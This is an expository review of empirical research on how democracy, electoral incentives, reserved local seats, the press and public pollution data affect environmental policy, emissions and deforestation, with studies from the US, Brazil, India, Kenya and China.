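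Democracy may not reduce corruption by itself. Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Economic, Human Development, and Climate Impacts of Democracy*, reviewed research published since 2010 and found that democracy improves economic growth but has mixed or null effects on corruption. A newly democratic country could therefore build more factories while its inspectors remain as corrupt as before.

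### Elections and civil liberties can pull in different directions

von Stein (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, argues that elections make governments do what citizens want, which may or may not be environmental protection. Civil liberties help whichever groups are powerful enough to use them. She tested these ideas by scoring countries separately on the fairness of their elections, the strength of their civil liberties and civil society, and the constraints on their leaders, such as a legislature that can block a decision.

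The table shows the main results from von Stein's online appendix, which cover 142 to 160 countries depending on the outcome. "Higher" means countries with more of the institution had more of the environmental problem, after she accounted for income, trade, population density and the other two institutions.

| Environmental problem | Fair elections | Civil liberties and civil society | Constraints on leaders |
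|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Higher | Lower | No clear link |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | Higher | Lower | No clear link |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Energy use | Higher | Lower | No clear link |
| Non-renewable energy use | Higher | Lower | No clear link |
| Land without protection | Lower | No clear link | No clear link |

On average, fair elections were associated with higher levels on all five measures of emissions and energy use, while civil liberties were associated with lower levels. For sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and energy use, the link with elections weakened as countries got richer. This fits von Stein's argument if voters in poor countries put growth first and voters in rich ones want cleaner air. The link between civil liberties and lower greenhouse gas emissions and energy use was weaker where manufacturing made up more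 of the economy, perhaps because manufacturers can use these freedoms too.

These results are suggestive, but the effects of institutions that usually occur together are hard to separate. Countries with fair elections tend to have strong civil liberties, and von Stein's scores for the two have a correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean they always moved together). She ran standard checks and also tested each institution alone, and judged that her results changed little. Some did change, though. In the models that account for manufacturing, civil liberties had no clear link with sulphur dioxide emissions when she included elections and constraints, but were associated with higher emissions when she left them out. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single result in the table.

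### Forests, fish and threatened species

Results for wildlife and forests are even less consistent. The 37 deforestation studies that Rydén and colleagues reviewed reached conflicting conclusions, and some of the conflicts may come from assuming that each step toward democracy has the same effect. Several studies found that forest cover falls when an autocracy becomes somewhat more democratic and recovers when it becomes more democratic still. If so, partly democratic countries clear the most forest, and a study's result will depend on how democratic the countries in its sample are.

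The relationship between democracy and forest cover also varies with income. In *Does Democracy Guarantee (De)Forestation?*, Vadlamannati and Gaarder (2017) studied 139 countries between 1990 and 2012 and found less forest cover in the more democratic ones. According to Rydén and colleagues, the association became positive at higher levels of economic development. A poor democracy may have a strong reason to cut down trees, since selling timber or farmland can pay for the roads and schools voters ask for.

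Only a few studies look at animals directly. Of the four on threatened species, three had mixed results and one found no relationship. Of the four on fisheries, two found better outcomes in democracies and two had mixed results. One of the mixed studies found that democracy was associated with more depleted fish stocks in poorer countries and healthier ones in richer countries.

Democracies do better on protected areas, though Rydén and colleagues point out that governments often allow mining, hunting and logging inside them and may lack the capacity to enforce the rules. But they also describe a study of 71 countries between 2000 and 2012 in which protected areas reduced deforestation more in the more democratic countries. At least some of democracies' commitments to protect land therefore seem to have an effect.

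### Whether democracy limits imported pollution

Rich democracies may move dirty production to other countries. To study the effects there, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Can Democracy Protect Lower-Income Countries From Becoming Pollution Havens?*, used data from 1990 to 2019 on 141 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Exports and foreign investment expand production, which usually raises emissions. The researchers hypothesized that this effect is smaller in democracies, because the elite that runs an autocracy collects a larger share of the profit.

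The data for each country and year include carbon dioxide emissions per person, exports and foreign investment as shares of the economy, and V-Dem's electoral democracy index. A measure of economic openness combines exports and investment. The regression compares each country with itself over time and removes the effects of shocks that hit all countries in the same year. It also includes the previous year's emissions, because a country's power plants and factories change slowly.

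More openness was associated with higher emissions in autocracies. The association weakened as the democracy score rose and became statistically insignificant between 0.4 and 0.6 on the index's scale from 0 to 1. To express this in tonnes, Bernauer and colleagues simulated a large but realistic increase in openness, equal to Guyana's range over the period. They ran the simulation at democracy scores of 0.32 and 0.81, Armenia's lowest and highest.

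At the lower democracy score, the increase in openness added about 0.13 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year. At the higher score, it made no significant difference. The gap between the two effects was 0.14 tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.21. That gap is about 4 percent of the average emissions in the countries studied, 3.36 tonnes per person. The finding held with other democracy scores, with all greenhouse gases included, or with China and India excluded.

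The 0.14 tonnes is therefore the amount by which democracy offsets one source of emissions, not the total difference in emissions per person between lower-income democracies and autocracies. Under the model for exports, a higher democracy score would go with slightly higher emissions in a country that exported nothing.

The study's measures also fit its theory imperfectly. Carbon dioxide doesn't make the factory's neighbours ill, so they have less reason to demand cuts in it than in soot or solvents. Carbon dioxide emissions may still rise and fall with local pollution if dirty factories emit both. The non-OECD group, which the paper describes as lower-income, also includes some very rich countries, such as Qatar.

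Bernauer and colleagues cite surveys to argue that people in lower-income countries consider environmental quality no less important to their lives than people in richer countries do. If this is right, poor democracies may do badly because their governments can't deliver cleaner production, or because voters face harder trade-offs. People may also say in a survey that the environment matters but vote against protecting it when a job is at stake.

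### When democracies decline

If democratic institutions improve climate policy, losing them might make it worse. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, tested this in 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. They looked at episodes of autocratization, a measurable decline in a country's democratic institutions. To count as an episode, a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index had to fall by 0.1, enough that uncertainty in the experts' ratings was unlikely to explain the change.

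They measured policy by counting the climate policies each country adopted in a year, using a database of more than 6,000 laws, strategies, targets and other measures. They measured results by greenhouse gas emissions per person, excluding emissions from changes in land use. They used data from countries and years without autocratization to estimate statistically what an autocratizing country would have done if its democracy had survived, then compared this estimate with what the country actually did.

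Autocratization had no statistically significant effect on either outcome under any of three estimation methods. In the main model, emissions were about 0.5 percent higher than predicted, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.5 percent lower to 1.5 percent higher. This makes a large immediate jump in emissions unlikely. But the model controls for the previous year's emissions, so a small yearly effect could still build up during a long decline in democracy.

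Bernauer and Böhmelt tried many alternative tests. They restricted the sample to right-wing governments, required a steeper fall in democracy, and replaced emissions with an ecological footprint that includes the goods a country imports. Only one of these tests came close to showing an effect, a 0.8 percent rise in emissions that was statistically significant only by a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Another test counted only the policies that matter most, those that experts thought could cut emissions substantially. Its estimate was so imprecise that it does not rule out a large effect in either direction.

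Bernauer and Böhmelt counted the policies that governments adopted but not the ones they dismantled, which is the study's biggest limitation. Suppose a new strongman abolishes a carbon tax, halves the environment ministry's budget and announces two energy-efficiency programmes. The count would include the two programmes but not the abolished tax or the budget cut. Bernauer and Böhmelt acknowledge this, and suggest that autocratization may gradually weaken existing policies through underfunding, rollback or selective enforcement. They also leave open whether current reversals of climate policy, such as those in the United States, could start a wider trend.

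The null result is compatible with Islam's finding that countries with a long record of democracy emit less. Wind farms, building codes and trained inspectors can outlast the government that put them in place, at least for a while. If the benefits of democracy accumulate over decades, they should also disappear slowly, and many of the episodes in the data are too recent or too short to show this.

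### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers deal with income. Rich countries are more likely to be democracies and have different industries, so in a raw comparison, an effect of wealth could look like an effect of democracy. Researchers therefore usually compare countries with similar incomes. But if democracy makes countries richer, as Lindberg and colleagues conclude, this adjustment removes one of democracy's effects.

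Suppose becoming democratic leads a country to emit 10 percent less per dollar of output and to produce 15 percent more. Its total emissions rise by 3.5 percent, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. A researcher who holds income constant will report that democracy cuts emissions by 10 percent, while one who doesn't will report that it raises them by 3.5 percent. Both are right, but the effect on the atmosphere depends on total emissions, which only the second figure measures.

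Measurement problems can also distort these comparisons. Autocracies may underreport their pollution, which would make them look cleaner than they are and hide a benefit of democracy. A country can also look worse because it measures more carefully. Rydén and colleagues warn that the number of species officially listed as threatened depends partly on how much research people have done, so a country with many biologists may appear to have more threatened species.

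Bernauer and colleagues found that democracies record lower emissions partly because they move some emissions abroad. Studies that count only emissions within a country's borders will therefore tend to err in the other direction, making democracies look cleaner than they are.

A single democracy score can also hide the effects of individual institutions. When von Stein replaced her three institutions with the Polity score, more democratic countries tended to do better on almost every outcome, and the apparent harm from elections no longer showed. Scores also differ in what they leave out. Polity doesn't measure how many people can vote, and Rydén and colleagues note that it gave the United States its maximum score in 1815, when women and enslaved people had no vote. A researcher who uses Polity therefore can't easily test whether giving more of the affected people a vote improves the environment.

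Researchers also have to guess how long democracy takes to affect the environment. Some of the biodiversity studies compared wildlife with the democracy score of the same year, and others with the score from up to 15 years before. A new government can ban logging in a week, but a forest takes decades to grow back, so the same reform could look ineffective in one study and successful in another.

### What averages can establish about cause

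When researchers compare countries, they can adjust only for differences they have measured. Oil wealth, for example, can keep an autocrat in power and also encourage people to burn cheap fuel. If researchers leave it out, autocracy will seem to cause emissions that oil would have caused under any government. Povitkina adjusted for oil production but still describes her comparisons between countries as associations, not as evidence of cause.

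Following the same country over time rules out fixed features, such as climate and terrain, as explanations for changes in pollution. But most countries' institutions change slowly, and when they do change, much else often changes too. If a revolution brings free elections in the same year that half the country's factories close, emissions will fall whatever the new voters want. Pollution can also affect politics, as when anger about dirty air helps to bring down a government.

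The evidence that democracy has a causal effect is therefore strongest for policy. Studies with different samples and measures consistently find that democracies promise more, and geography and old power plants constrain a government's promises less than its emissions. Democracy is unlikely to bring large emissions cuts everywhere, since so many studies would probably have found them, but it could still have large effects in particular places. An average effect near zero could mean that democracy rarely matters, or that it lowers emissions in rich countries with little corruption and raises them in poor, corrupt ones.

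National averages also can't show whether a politician cleaned up a river because voters threatened to remove her. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing officials in one country who face re-election with those who don't, since both groups work under the same constitution and national laws.

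## Elections and the incentives of office-holders

Elections can protect a commons when officials fear losing the votes of the people who bear the harm. They can also damage one, because candidates can win votes by offering forest land, logging permits or cheaper fuel. Researchers have compared officials who can stand again with those who can't, and election years with other years in the same places.

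### Governors who can't stand again

List and Sturm (2006) argue in *How Elections Matter* that a small group of single-issue voters can make politicians pay attention to environmental policy. Without such voters, there would be good reason to doubt that elections affect it, because each voter has one vote to cast on everything a governor does, and most voters care more about taxes than about the environment.

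Suppose 4 percent of a state's voters will back any governor who protects rivers, 1 percent will back any governor who doesn't, and everyone else votes on taxes. Protecting rivers then brings a governor 3 more points of the vote than neglecting them. In a close race, this might raise her chance of winning from 45 to 60 percent, which could persuade even a governor who dislikes regulation. If she is already 97 percent certain to win, the extra votes barely change her chances and she can follow her own views. In a state where opponents of regulation are the larger group, the incentive is reversed, and a governor who would like to protect rivers may hold back. A governor who is legally barred from another term has no reason to court either group.

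List and Sturm tested this theory in 48 US states between 1970 and 2000. They compared years when the governor could stand again with years when a term limit prevented it. They measured policy by state spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which averaged about $27 per person in 1982–84 dollars. They classed the eight states with the largest shares of residents belonging to three big environmental organisations as "green", and the other 40 as "brown".

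The table shows how spending per person changed when the governor could not stand again.

| | Brown states | Green states |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | +$1.12 (4 percent) | −$1.71 (6 percent) |
| Change if the last election was a tie | +$2.48 (9 percent) | −$5.43 (20 percent) |
| Last vote share at which the change disappears | about 70 percent | about 65 percent |

The prospect of re-election seems to have raised environmental spending in green states and lowered it in brown ones. Across all 48 states, spending rose by about 3 percent when governors no longer faced re-election, so electoral pressure reduced it slightly on average.

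Campaign money probably does not explain the pattern in green states. In the 1998 governors' races in those eight states, environmental groups gave $26,856 in total, while electric utilities gave $837,122 and the oil and gas industry gave almost $1.1 million. Environmental groups probably had more influence through their members' votes.

List and Sturm compare each state with itself to rule out lasting differences between states, and adjust for nationwide changes and each state's steady trend. But a governor in a final term has usually won re-election and has more experience than one in a first term. According to *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, limited data prevent studies of this kind from fully separating the effects of incentives from those of who gets re-elected. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011)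 partly addressed this problem by comparing governors who had served equally long, only some of whom could stand again. They attribute the remaining difference in performance to accountability, but they studied general government performance, not environmental policy.

The evidence that voters can push a governor to protect the environment also comes from only a few states. Only four of the eight green states had a term limit in force, so the green-state result depends on governors of California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon. When List and Sturm classed ten states as green instead of eight, the difference between green and brown states was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. They expected a smaller difference because the added states have fewer environmentalists, but the result is still less secure than the one for brown states.

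Spending is also a policy output. The results for pollution were in the same direction but weaker, and were statistically significant only for sulphur dioxide after 1975. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) adds some evidence on outcomes. Power plants spent less on controlling water pollution, and polluted more, when their state had a Democratic governor who could not stand again. The likely reason is that the plants expected weaker enforcement.

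### Forests as campaign gifts

Forest land is unusually convenient for politicians to give away before an election, because governments own most of the world's forests and giving away land requires no money from the budget. Protecting a forest benefits many people slowly, through cleaner water and fewer floods, while a plot of farmland benefits a particular family at once, and the family knows which politician provided it. Sanford (2018), in a draft study of elections and deforestation, adds that a new government may take the land back, especially if the old one granted it informally. The family then has a reason to keep voting for the politician who gave it the land.

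Sanford's main example is Kenya, where President Daniel arap Moi's government opened protected forests to settlers around the country's first competitive elections in the 1990s. A senior Kenyan official said in 1998 that "if an election were held every year, there would be no forest left." The Mau Forest Reserve extends over three counties. Farmers have cleared most of the reserve's forest in Nakuru, where elections were close. Most of the forest still stands in Narok, which reliably voted for the opposition, and in Bomet, which reliably voted for Moi's party.

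*Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* (Sanford, 2023) combined satellite data on forest cover with the results of more than 1,000 national elections between 1982 and 2016. Countries that became democratic lost an additional 0.8 percentage points of their forest cover each year. Years with close elections had over 1 percentage point more forest loss than years without elections. Forest loss increased by 0.7 percentage points a year for every 10-point drop in the winner's margin.

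These effects are about 5 to 10 times the average global rate of forest loss. Sanford's earlier draft, which used different forest data and 523 elections, found that forest loss was at most about 30 percent higher in close election years than in years without elections. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

The draft likewise compares each small area of land with itself over time, and adjusts for economic growth, population and worldwide changes such as commodity prices. But Sanford acknowledges that this doesn't fully establish causation. An economic crisis could lead to a close election and also drive people to clear land, and a transition to democracy may weaken the police and forestry service for a few years.

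Morpurgo and colleagues (2023), in *The role of elections as drivers of tropical deforestation*, also found more forest loss in years with competitive elections than in years with uncompetitive ones. Morpurgo blames politicians who use land to win over voters, but Mongabay's *Do elections spur deforestation* (2023) reports another explanation that the researchers considered. Even if no candidate gives away forest, people may clear it before an election because they fear that the winner will protect it.

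Sanford's figures also don't show that long-established democracies lose more forest. Bohmelt and Bernauer (2025) stress in *New evidence reveals curvilinear relationship between levels of democracy and deforestation* that he studied countries becoming democratic, not democracy as such. They found a curved relationship between level of democracy and deforestation, which some of the national comparisons also suggested.

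### Mayors, inspectors and donors in Brazil

Studies within one country avoid some of these problems. *Re-election incentives and deforestation cycles in the Brazilian Amazon* (Pailler, 2018) used data on Amazon municipalities from 2002 to 2012. Deforestation rose by 8 to 10 percent in election years when the mayor was running for re-election. The additional clearing made up 4 percent of all forest lost since the 2004 elections.

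Pailler's estimated effect is much smaller than Sanford's. If a municipality normally lost 1 percent of its forest a year, Pailler's effect would raise the loss to about 1.1 percent, while Sanford's additional percentage point would double it. The two studies cover different elections, but Pailler's estimate is probably a better guide to how much one local official's campaign can affect forest loss.

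National events such as a rise in beef prices can't easily explain Pailler's result, since they affect municipalities whether or not the mayor is running. Differences between the mayors are harder to rule out. Some don't run because they have reached a term limit, but others may stay out because they expect to lose, and their municipalities may differ in ways that also affect forests. Still, Pailler found that the increase in deforestation was linked to corruption and campaign finance, not to changes in agricultural policy. This fits the idea that mayors allow forest clearing in exchange for help with their campaigns.

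Elections can provide a stronger test when districts hold them in different years, because a national boom or drought is then unlikely to coincide with every district's election. Cisneros, Kis-Katos and Nuryartono (2021) studied Indonesia, where districts elect their mayors in different years for historical reasons. They used this variation to provide what they call the first causal evidence of how the pressure to win an election interacts with the profits from planting oil palm.

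The effect of elections on deforestation also varies within countries. Ruggiero, Pfaff and colleagues (2021), in *Election cycles affect deforestation within Brazil's Atlantic Forest*, followed 2,253 municipalities from 1991 to 2014. Federal and state election years increased deforestation in municipalities already losing more forest, while municipal election years increased it in those losing less.

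This unevenness may arise partly because governments choose where to enforce the law. In the working paper *The Political Logic of Persistent Deforestation*, Beramendi and Goncalves (2026) compared the deforestation that Brazil's federal authorities detected in each Amazon municipality with the fines and land-use bans they imposed there. Stricter enforcement reduced the governing party's share of the vote in the next election. The Workers' Party, which was committed to protecting the forest, eased enforcement in the municipalities that mattered most to its national result and in those that gained most from high crop prices.

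Brazil had satellites, strict laws and a capable federal agency by then, so weak state capacity doesn't explain this leniency. Beramendi and Goncalves suggest that political competition may work differently for preserving a public good than for providing one. A politician who opens a clinic gains support from its patients, but protecting a forest mainly angers ranchers, because the people who benefit from it live all over the country and hardly notice.

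Politicians also need campaign money, and some donors want to clear land. VoxDev, a website that summarises development research, describes evidence that campaign donations in Colombia buy weaker environmental enforcement. In Brazil, landowners sometimes hold office themselves. Katovich and Moffette cite a 2022 investigation that found 1,900 cases over two decades in which landholders accused of environmental violations won public office in the Amazon.

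More scrutiny of officials doesn't always protect the environment. VoxDev reports that random audits of municipal finances increased deforestation in election years. Mayors who could no longer misuse the budget may have used forests to reward supporters instead, since the audits didn't track forest loss.

### Reserved seats in India's forests

India changed who held local office in some of its forests, so researchers can study representation separately from competition for votes. The Scheduled Tribes, a legal category of about 104 million people, are among India's poorest citizens, and many live in or near forests. The constitution designates parts of nine states as Scheduled Areas to protect the tribes' interests. In 1996 a law called PESA extended elected local councils to these areas and reserved every council chair and at least half of the seats for members of the Scheduled Tribes. Elsewhere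 in India, the quotas rotate, so a village may have a reserved seat for one five-year term and lose it at the next election.

*Representation and Forest Conservation* (Gulzar, Lal and Pasquale, 2023) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in forests in Scheduled Areas after the first PESA election with the change in other parts of the same states. If forest cover rose by 3 points in Scheduled Areas and by 2 points elsewhere, for example, the method would attribute the extra point to the new councils.

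The analysis focused on places that had some forest to begin with. In the preferred model, PESA raised an index of tree cover by 0.36 points on a 100-point scale, or about 3 percent of the average for Scheduled Areas. In a second satellite record, annual deforestation fell by about 0.07 hectares per village, roughly half the average for those areas.

Gulzar and colleagues describe all six of their main estimates as significant at the 1 percent level, but their published standard errors support this for only two, including the preferred estimate for tree cover. The preferred estimate for deforestation is significant only at the 5 percent level, and two others aren't significant at any conventional level. The evidence for a benefit is therefore good but less uniform than they suggest.

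Their design rules out, as explanations, fixed differences between villages, such as remoteness, and any policy that affected a whole state in the same year. They also matched places with similar earlier trends in forest cover and night-time lighting, and found that the improvement appeared only after the councils were elected. They can't rule out every other change that reached Scheduled Areas at the same time as the elections.

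PESA introduced councils and quotas together, so either could have helped the forests. To separate their effects, Gulzar and colleagues studied the parts of India that received councils with rotating quotas from 1993. Forest cover there did not improve, and may have fallen slightly. Jharkhand allows a more direct comparison, because it held its first local elections everywhere in 2010 but had the fixed quotas only in its Scheduled Areas. Deforestation fell strongly in those areas relative to the rest of the state, although average forest cover did not change.

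A 2006 law that gave forest dwellers legal rights to land and forest produce had no detectable additional effect in Scheduled Areas. This test would not detect any benefit that the law brought equally to Scheduled Areas and other areas. But the result fits the view that people need political power to use their rights.

### Why the seats had a different effect

In a competitive election, candidates have most reason to please voters who might change sides, who may not be the people who depend on a forest. Suppose a standing forest is worth $800 to each of the 500 people who gather bamboo and leaves there, and clearing it would create farmland worth $300 to each of 1,000 settlers. Clearing would destroy $400,000 of value to create $300,000. But if the settlers are undecided and the gatherers always vote for the opposition, a candidate gains votes by promising the settlers the land. A council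 led by the gatherers would probably refuse to let the forest be cleared.

The forest also gives the gatherers an income every year, so they don't need unusual patience or concern for the climate to protect it. In 2016 a group of villages called Rahu, in the state of Maharashtra, gained official rights to 1,300 hectares of forest under PESA and the 2006 law. The villagers sell bamboo and tendu leaves, which manufacturers use to make cigarettes, and organise patrols against fire and theft. For them, the benefits of conservation are much less slow and thinly spread than those that politicians find easy to sacrifice.

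PESA also gave village assemblies a say over industrial projects such as mines. Gulzar and colleagues found that forests closest to mines had suffered most before PESA and improved most after it. New conflicts over mining became about 13 percent more common in the more forested areas, though this estimate is statistically significant only by a weak standard. In Zendepar, another village in Maharashtra, members of the Gond tribe boycotted local elections in 2012 over a proposed iron ore mine. They voted only after the district administration confirmed in writing that it had not cleared any mining project in the area. Refusing to vote gave the villagers some leverage because officials evidently wanted the election to go ahead.

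These explanations depend on forest communities wanting to keep their forests, which isn't always true. If a mining company offered each of the 500 gatherers $1,000, their council would have a reason to accept, however much the mine harmed people downstream. Community members can also disagree. Gulzar and colleagues cite research from Jharkhand in which richer tribal villagers had an interest in commercial timber, while poorer ones depended on gathering other forest products.

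Agarwal, Sharma and Roy (2023) found a less favourable result for village councils. They compared about 20,000 villages in the state of Chhattisgarh, some of which had a reserved state assembly seat, PESA councils, or both. In the published version, *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation*, forest cover was higher in villages with only a reserved assembly seat, but lower in those with only PESA councils. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that representatives may favour quick revenue, local elites or new infrastructure over conservation.

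Gulzar and colleagues measured changes after the councils began and averaged them over several states, while Agarwal and colleagues compared different kinds of villages within Chhattisgarh. The average effect could be positive even if the councils did harm in Chhattisgarh, or villages there with only PESA councils could have had less forest for other reasons. Until researchers resolve the disagreement, the Indian evidence supports reserved seats mainly where the people who fill them earn more from a standing forest than from a cleared one.

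## The press and public information about pollution

People who live beside a chemical plant usually can't see what comes out of its chimney, so they need the government, a newspaper or an outsider with a rooftop monitor to measure the pollution and tell them about it. Researchers have studied whether plants and cities become cleaner when this information is published, and whether plants pollute more after the local newspaper closes.

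### From a measurement to cleaner air

Information reduces pollution only if five steps succeed. Someone has to measure the pollution, publish the result and trace it to a polluter. The public then has to react, and the firm or the government has to respond. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

According to *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Energy and Environment Lab, at least one billion people live in countries whose national governments don't monitor air pollution. Other governments measure pollution but withhold the results, as the Soviet Union often did. Asia accounts for 80 percent of the years of life lost to fine particles, which can damage the lungs and heart, but only 7 percent of Asian governments publish their readings.

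A published pollution reading may not show who is responsible. Smoke over a city can come from power plants, old buses or burning straw, and if a dozen factories share a river, each can blame the others. Separate figures for each plant solve this problem, but often only the plant can supply them.

A local newspaper can have reasons to ignore pollution figures, so the public may never hear about them. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, note that American local newspapers earn about 60 percent of their revenue from advertising, some of it from the companies they would have to criticise. Many of their readers may also work for those companies. One study they cite found that the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont during an environmental scandal.

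Officials may ignore complaints even from a well-informed public, perhaps because they suspect that AI wrote them, or they may lack the power to act. Complaints work better when other people can see them. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* describes an experiment in China in which Buntaine and colleagues (2024) compared private appeals to regulators with public complaints on social media about the same kind of violation. The public complaints reduced firms' violations by 60 percent and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions by 12 percent. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that publicity made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest. This fits Klick's argument that an autocrat may clean the air to keep people content.

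### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required many factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant every year in the Toxics Release Inventory. The rule relies on neighbours, customers, investors and journalists to make large releases embarrassing or expensive, and doesn't itself limit what a plant may release.

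The effect of a disclosure rule is hard to measure because nobody has comparable figures from before it began. If reported releases fall afterwards, the cause could be the publicity, stricter regulation or the closure of old factories. Researchers have therefore looked at later changes to the inventory, such as its extension in 1998, when EPA added several heavily polluting industries. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland quote an environmental campaigner who said the news was how much these plants polluted, not that they did.

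Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when EPA added chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants improved faster if they were small, close to their company's headquarters or part of a privately held firm. The finding about privately held firms is some evidence against the theory that the inventory works by frightening shareholders, since these firms have no share price to protect.

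Large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. Suppose a plant releases 90 tonnes of a mild irritant and 10 tonnes of a chemical that causes cancer. If it cuts only the irritant, by 30 tonnes, its total falls by 30 percent, and a newspaper that prints only the total will report a large improvement even though the neighbours' risk of cancer has not changed.

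### Newspapers near polluting plants

Few people look up a factory in a federal database, so most who learn about its emissions probably hear about them from someone else. *Press and leaks* (Campa 2018) combined the inventory's data for 1996 to 2009 with data on newspapers' locations and content. Newspapers were more likely to report the emissions of plants near their headquarters. Plants with more newspapers nearby released less, but only in consumer-goods industries. When newspapers covered a consumer-goods plant's emissions, the plant cut them by 29 percent relative to plants without coverage.

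Campa found the link between more newspapers and cleaner plants only among makers of consumer goods. If the link were due to other differences between places, such as richer residents or stricter inspectors, it should appear among all kinds of plants. There was also no evidence that the emissions of covered plants were already moving differently before the coverage. This makes it less likely that newspapers wrote about plants just after an unusually bad year, when emissions were going to fall anyway.

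Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* reports that only 4 percent of the 20 biggest polluters in each state received any local coverage of their pollution figures. This may be because local newspapers have few environmental specialists. Newspapers may still influence plants they never write about. In a 2012 version of the paper, Campa modelled a "threat of coverage", in which firms cut emissions because a newspaper might report them.

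If the restraint comes from customers, it protects people unevenly. A company that sells shampoo can lose sales when a newspaper reports its emissions, even if its customers live a thousand miles from the plant. A smelter that sells metal to other companies is less likely to lose sales this way, however many people live next to it. So these results show that publicity can reduce pollution, but not that it does so by giving the affected people more influence over their government.

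### After a newspaper closes

Heese and colleagues studied the effect of losing press scrutiny by identifying 33 closures of daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 facilities of publicly listed companies in 49 counties. They compared each facility's federal violations in the three years before and after the closure with those of facilities in places where no newspaper closed.

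After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. These figures aren't percentage changes in the totals, because the study measured the logarithm of one plus each quantity, and most facilities have no violation in a given year. In a typical year, 60 facilities in the sample have about ten detected violations between them. An eleventh, with the typical penalty of about $15,000, would raise the two measures by about 1.2 and 16 percent, so a closure seems to add roughly one violation for every ten. Heese and colleagues infer that the violations also became more serious, but extra violations with typical penalties would produce similar increases.

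A declining local economy could both bankrupt a newspaper and lead factories to break the law. Heese and colleagues adjusted for unemployment and the size of the labour force, and found the effect mainly in counties with few local newspapers. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law. Closures that followed its arrival also led to more violations. Extra inspections don't seem to explain the increase, at least for workplace safety, where the number of inspections didn't change significantly.

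The main result is limited evidence about pollution, though, because about 57 percent of the violations concerned workplace safety and the result held when the researchers left out environmental violations. They tested pollution separately on 862 facilities that also appeared in the Toxics Release Inventory, only some of which had lost a local newspaper. Reported toxic releases rose by about 18 percent after a newspaper closed.

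### Cleaner plants or cleaner reports

Plants supply the inventory's figures themselves, so a plant that wants to look cleaner can install a filter or choose an estimation method that gives a lower figure. Disclosure may therefore change reported emissions more than actual emissions, and some of the 29 percent fall that Campa found could reflect changes in reporting alone.

The same problem could explain the rise in reported toxic releases after newspapers close. A plant has less reason to understate its figures once no local journalist is likely to look at them, so its reported releases could rise while its actual pollution stayed the same. Misreporting is less likely to explain the increase in penalties, since federal agencies record those, but most of the underlying violations did not involve pollution.

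Researchers can test this objection by comparing a plant's reports with measurements that the plant doesn't control. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) makes this comparison for companies that activist investors had pressed to become cleaner. The companies' plants reported lower toxic releases, and air quality within a mile of the plants also improved. The companies also spent more on equipment to reduce pollution, which they would not have needed if they were only changing their reports.

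This shows that reported reductions can be real when outsiders put pressure on a company, but not that the reductions after newspaper coverage were real, since an investor with a large stake can press managers much harder than a journalist can. Air monitors near one plant would also miss any pollution that the company had moved to another. Heese and colleagues acknowledge that companies may similarly shift misconduct toward places that have lost their newspaper.

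### Air readings from US embassies

Some of the best evidence that information reduces pollution comes from air monitors at US diplomatic sites. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor, partly to protect its diplomats' health, and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The State Department later did the same in other countries. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, studied more than 40 of these sites in cities that previously had little reliable monitoring.

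Jha and La Nauze used satellite estimates of fine particles because these cover the years before the embassies installed monitors. Pollution fell substantially after the embassies began to publish their readings. This lowered the risk of early death for more than 300 million people, according to the summary in *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data*. The University of Queensland (2022) reported that the resulting health benefits were worth 171 million Australian dollars a year for the median city. The programme probably also saved money for the US government, which pays diplomats extra to work in polluted cities.

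Local officials controlled neither the embassy monitors nor the satellites, so they could not have produced this result by changing their own reports. But the study can't fully explain why the air improved. The economist Marshall Burke told Schoenberger, who wrote about the study for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that greater awareness had presumably led local officials to act. The readings measured a city's air, not the emissions of individual polluters, so the pressure would have fallen on the government instead of on particular firms.

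Beijing alone can't show whether the embassy's pollution readings led the government to act. Interest in the readings grew during a severe smog in January 2013, and *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* describes how China then greatly expanded its own monitoring. People could see and smell that smog, so the government might have acted without the embassy. A comparison of many cities is more convincing, but the State Department chose where to put its monitors. If it tended to choose cities where pollution was already becoming a political issue, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

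### What US agencies have stopped publishing

The State Department suspended public access to the embassy data in March 2025. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that they had used the data to study how cleaner air during the pandemic affected health in five Indian cities. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* had accepted their paper, but then withdrew the acceptance because other researchers could no longer obtain the raw data. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, which lists US environmental programmes that have ended since 2025, records that the monitoring itself stopped that year.

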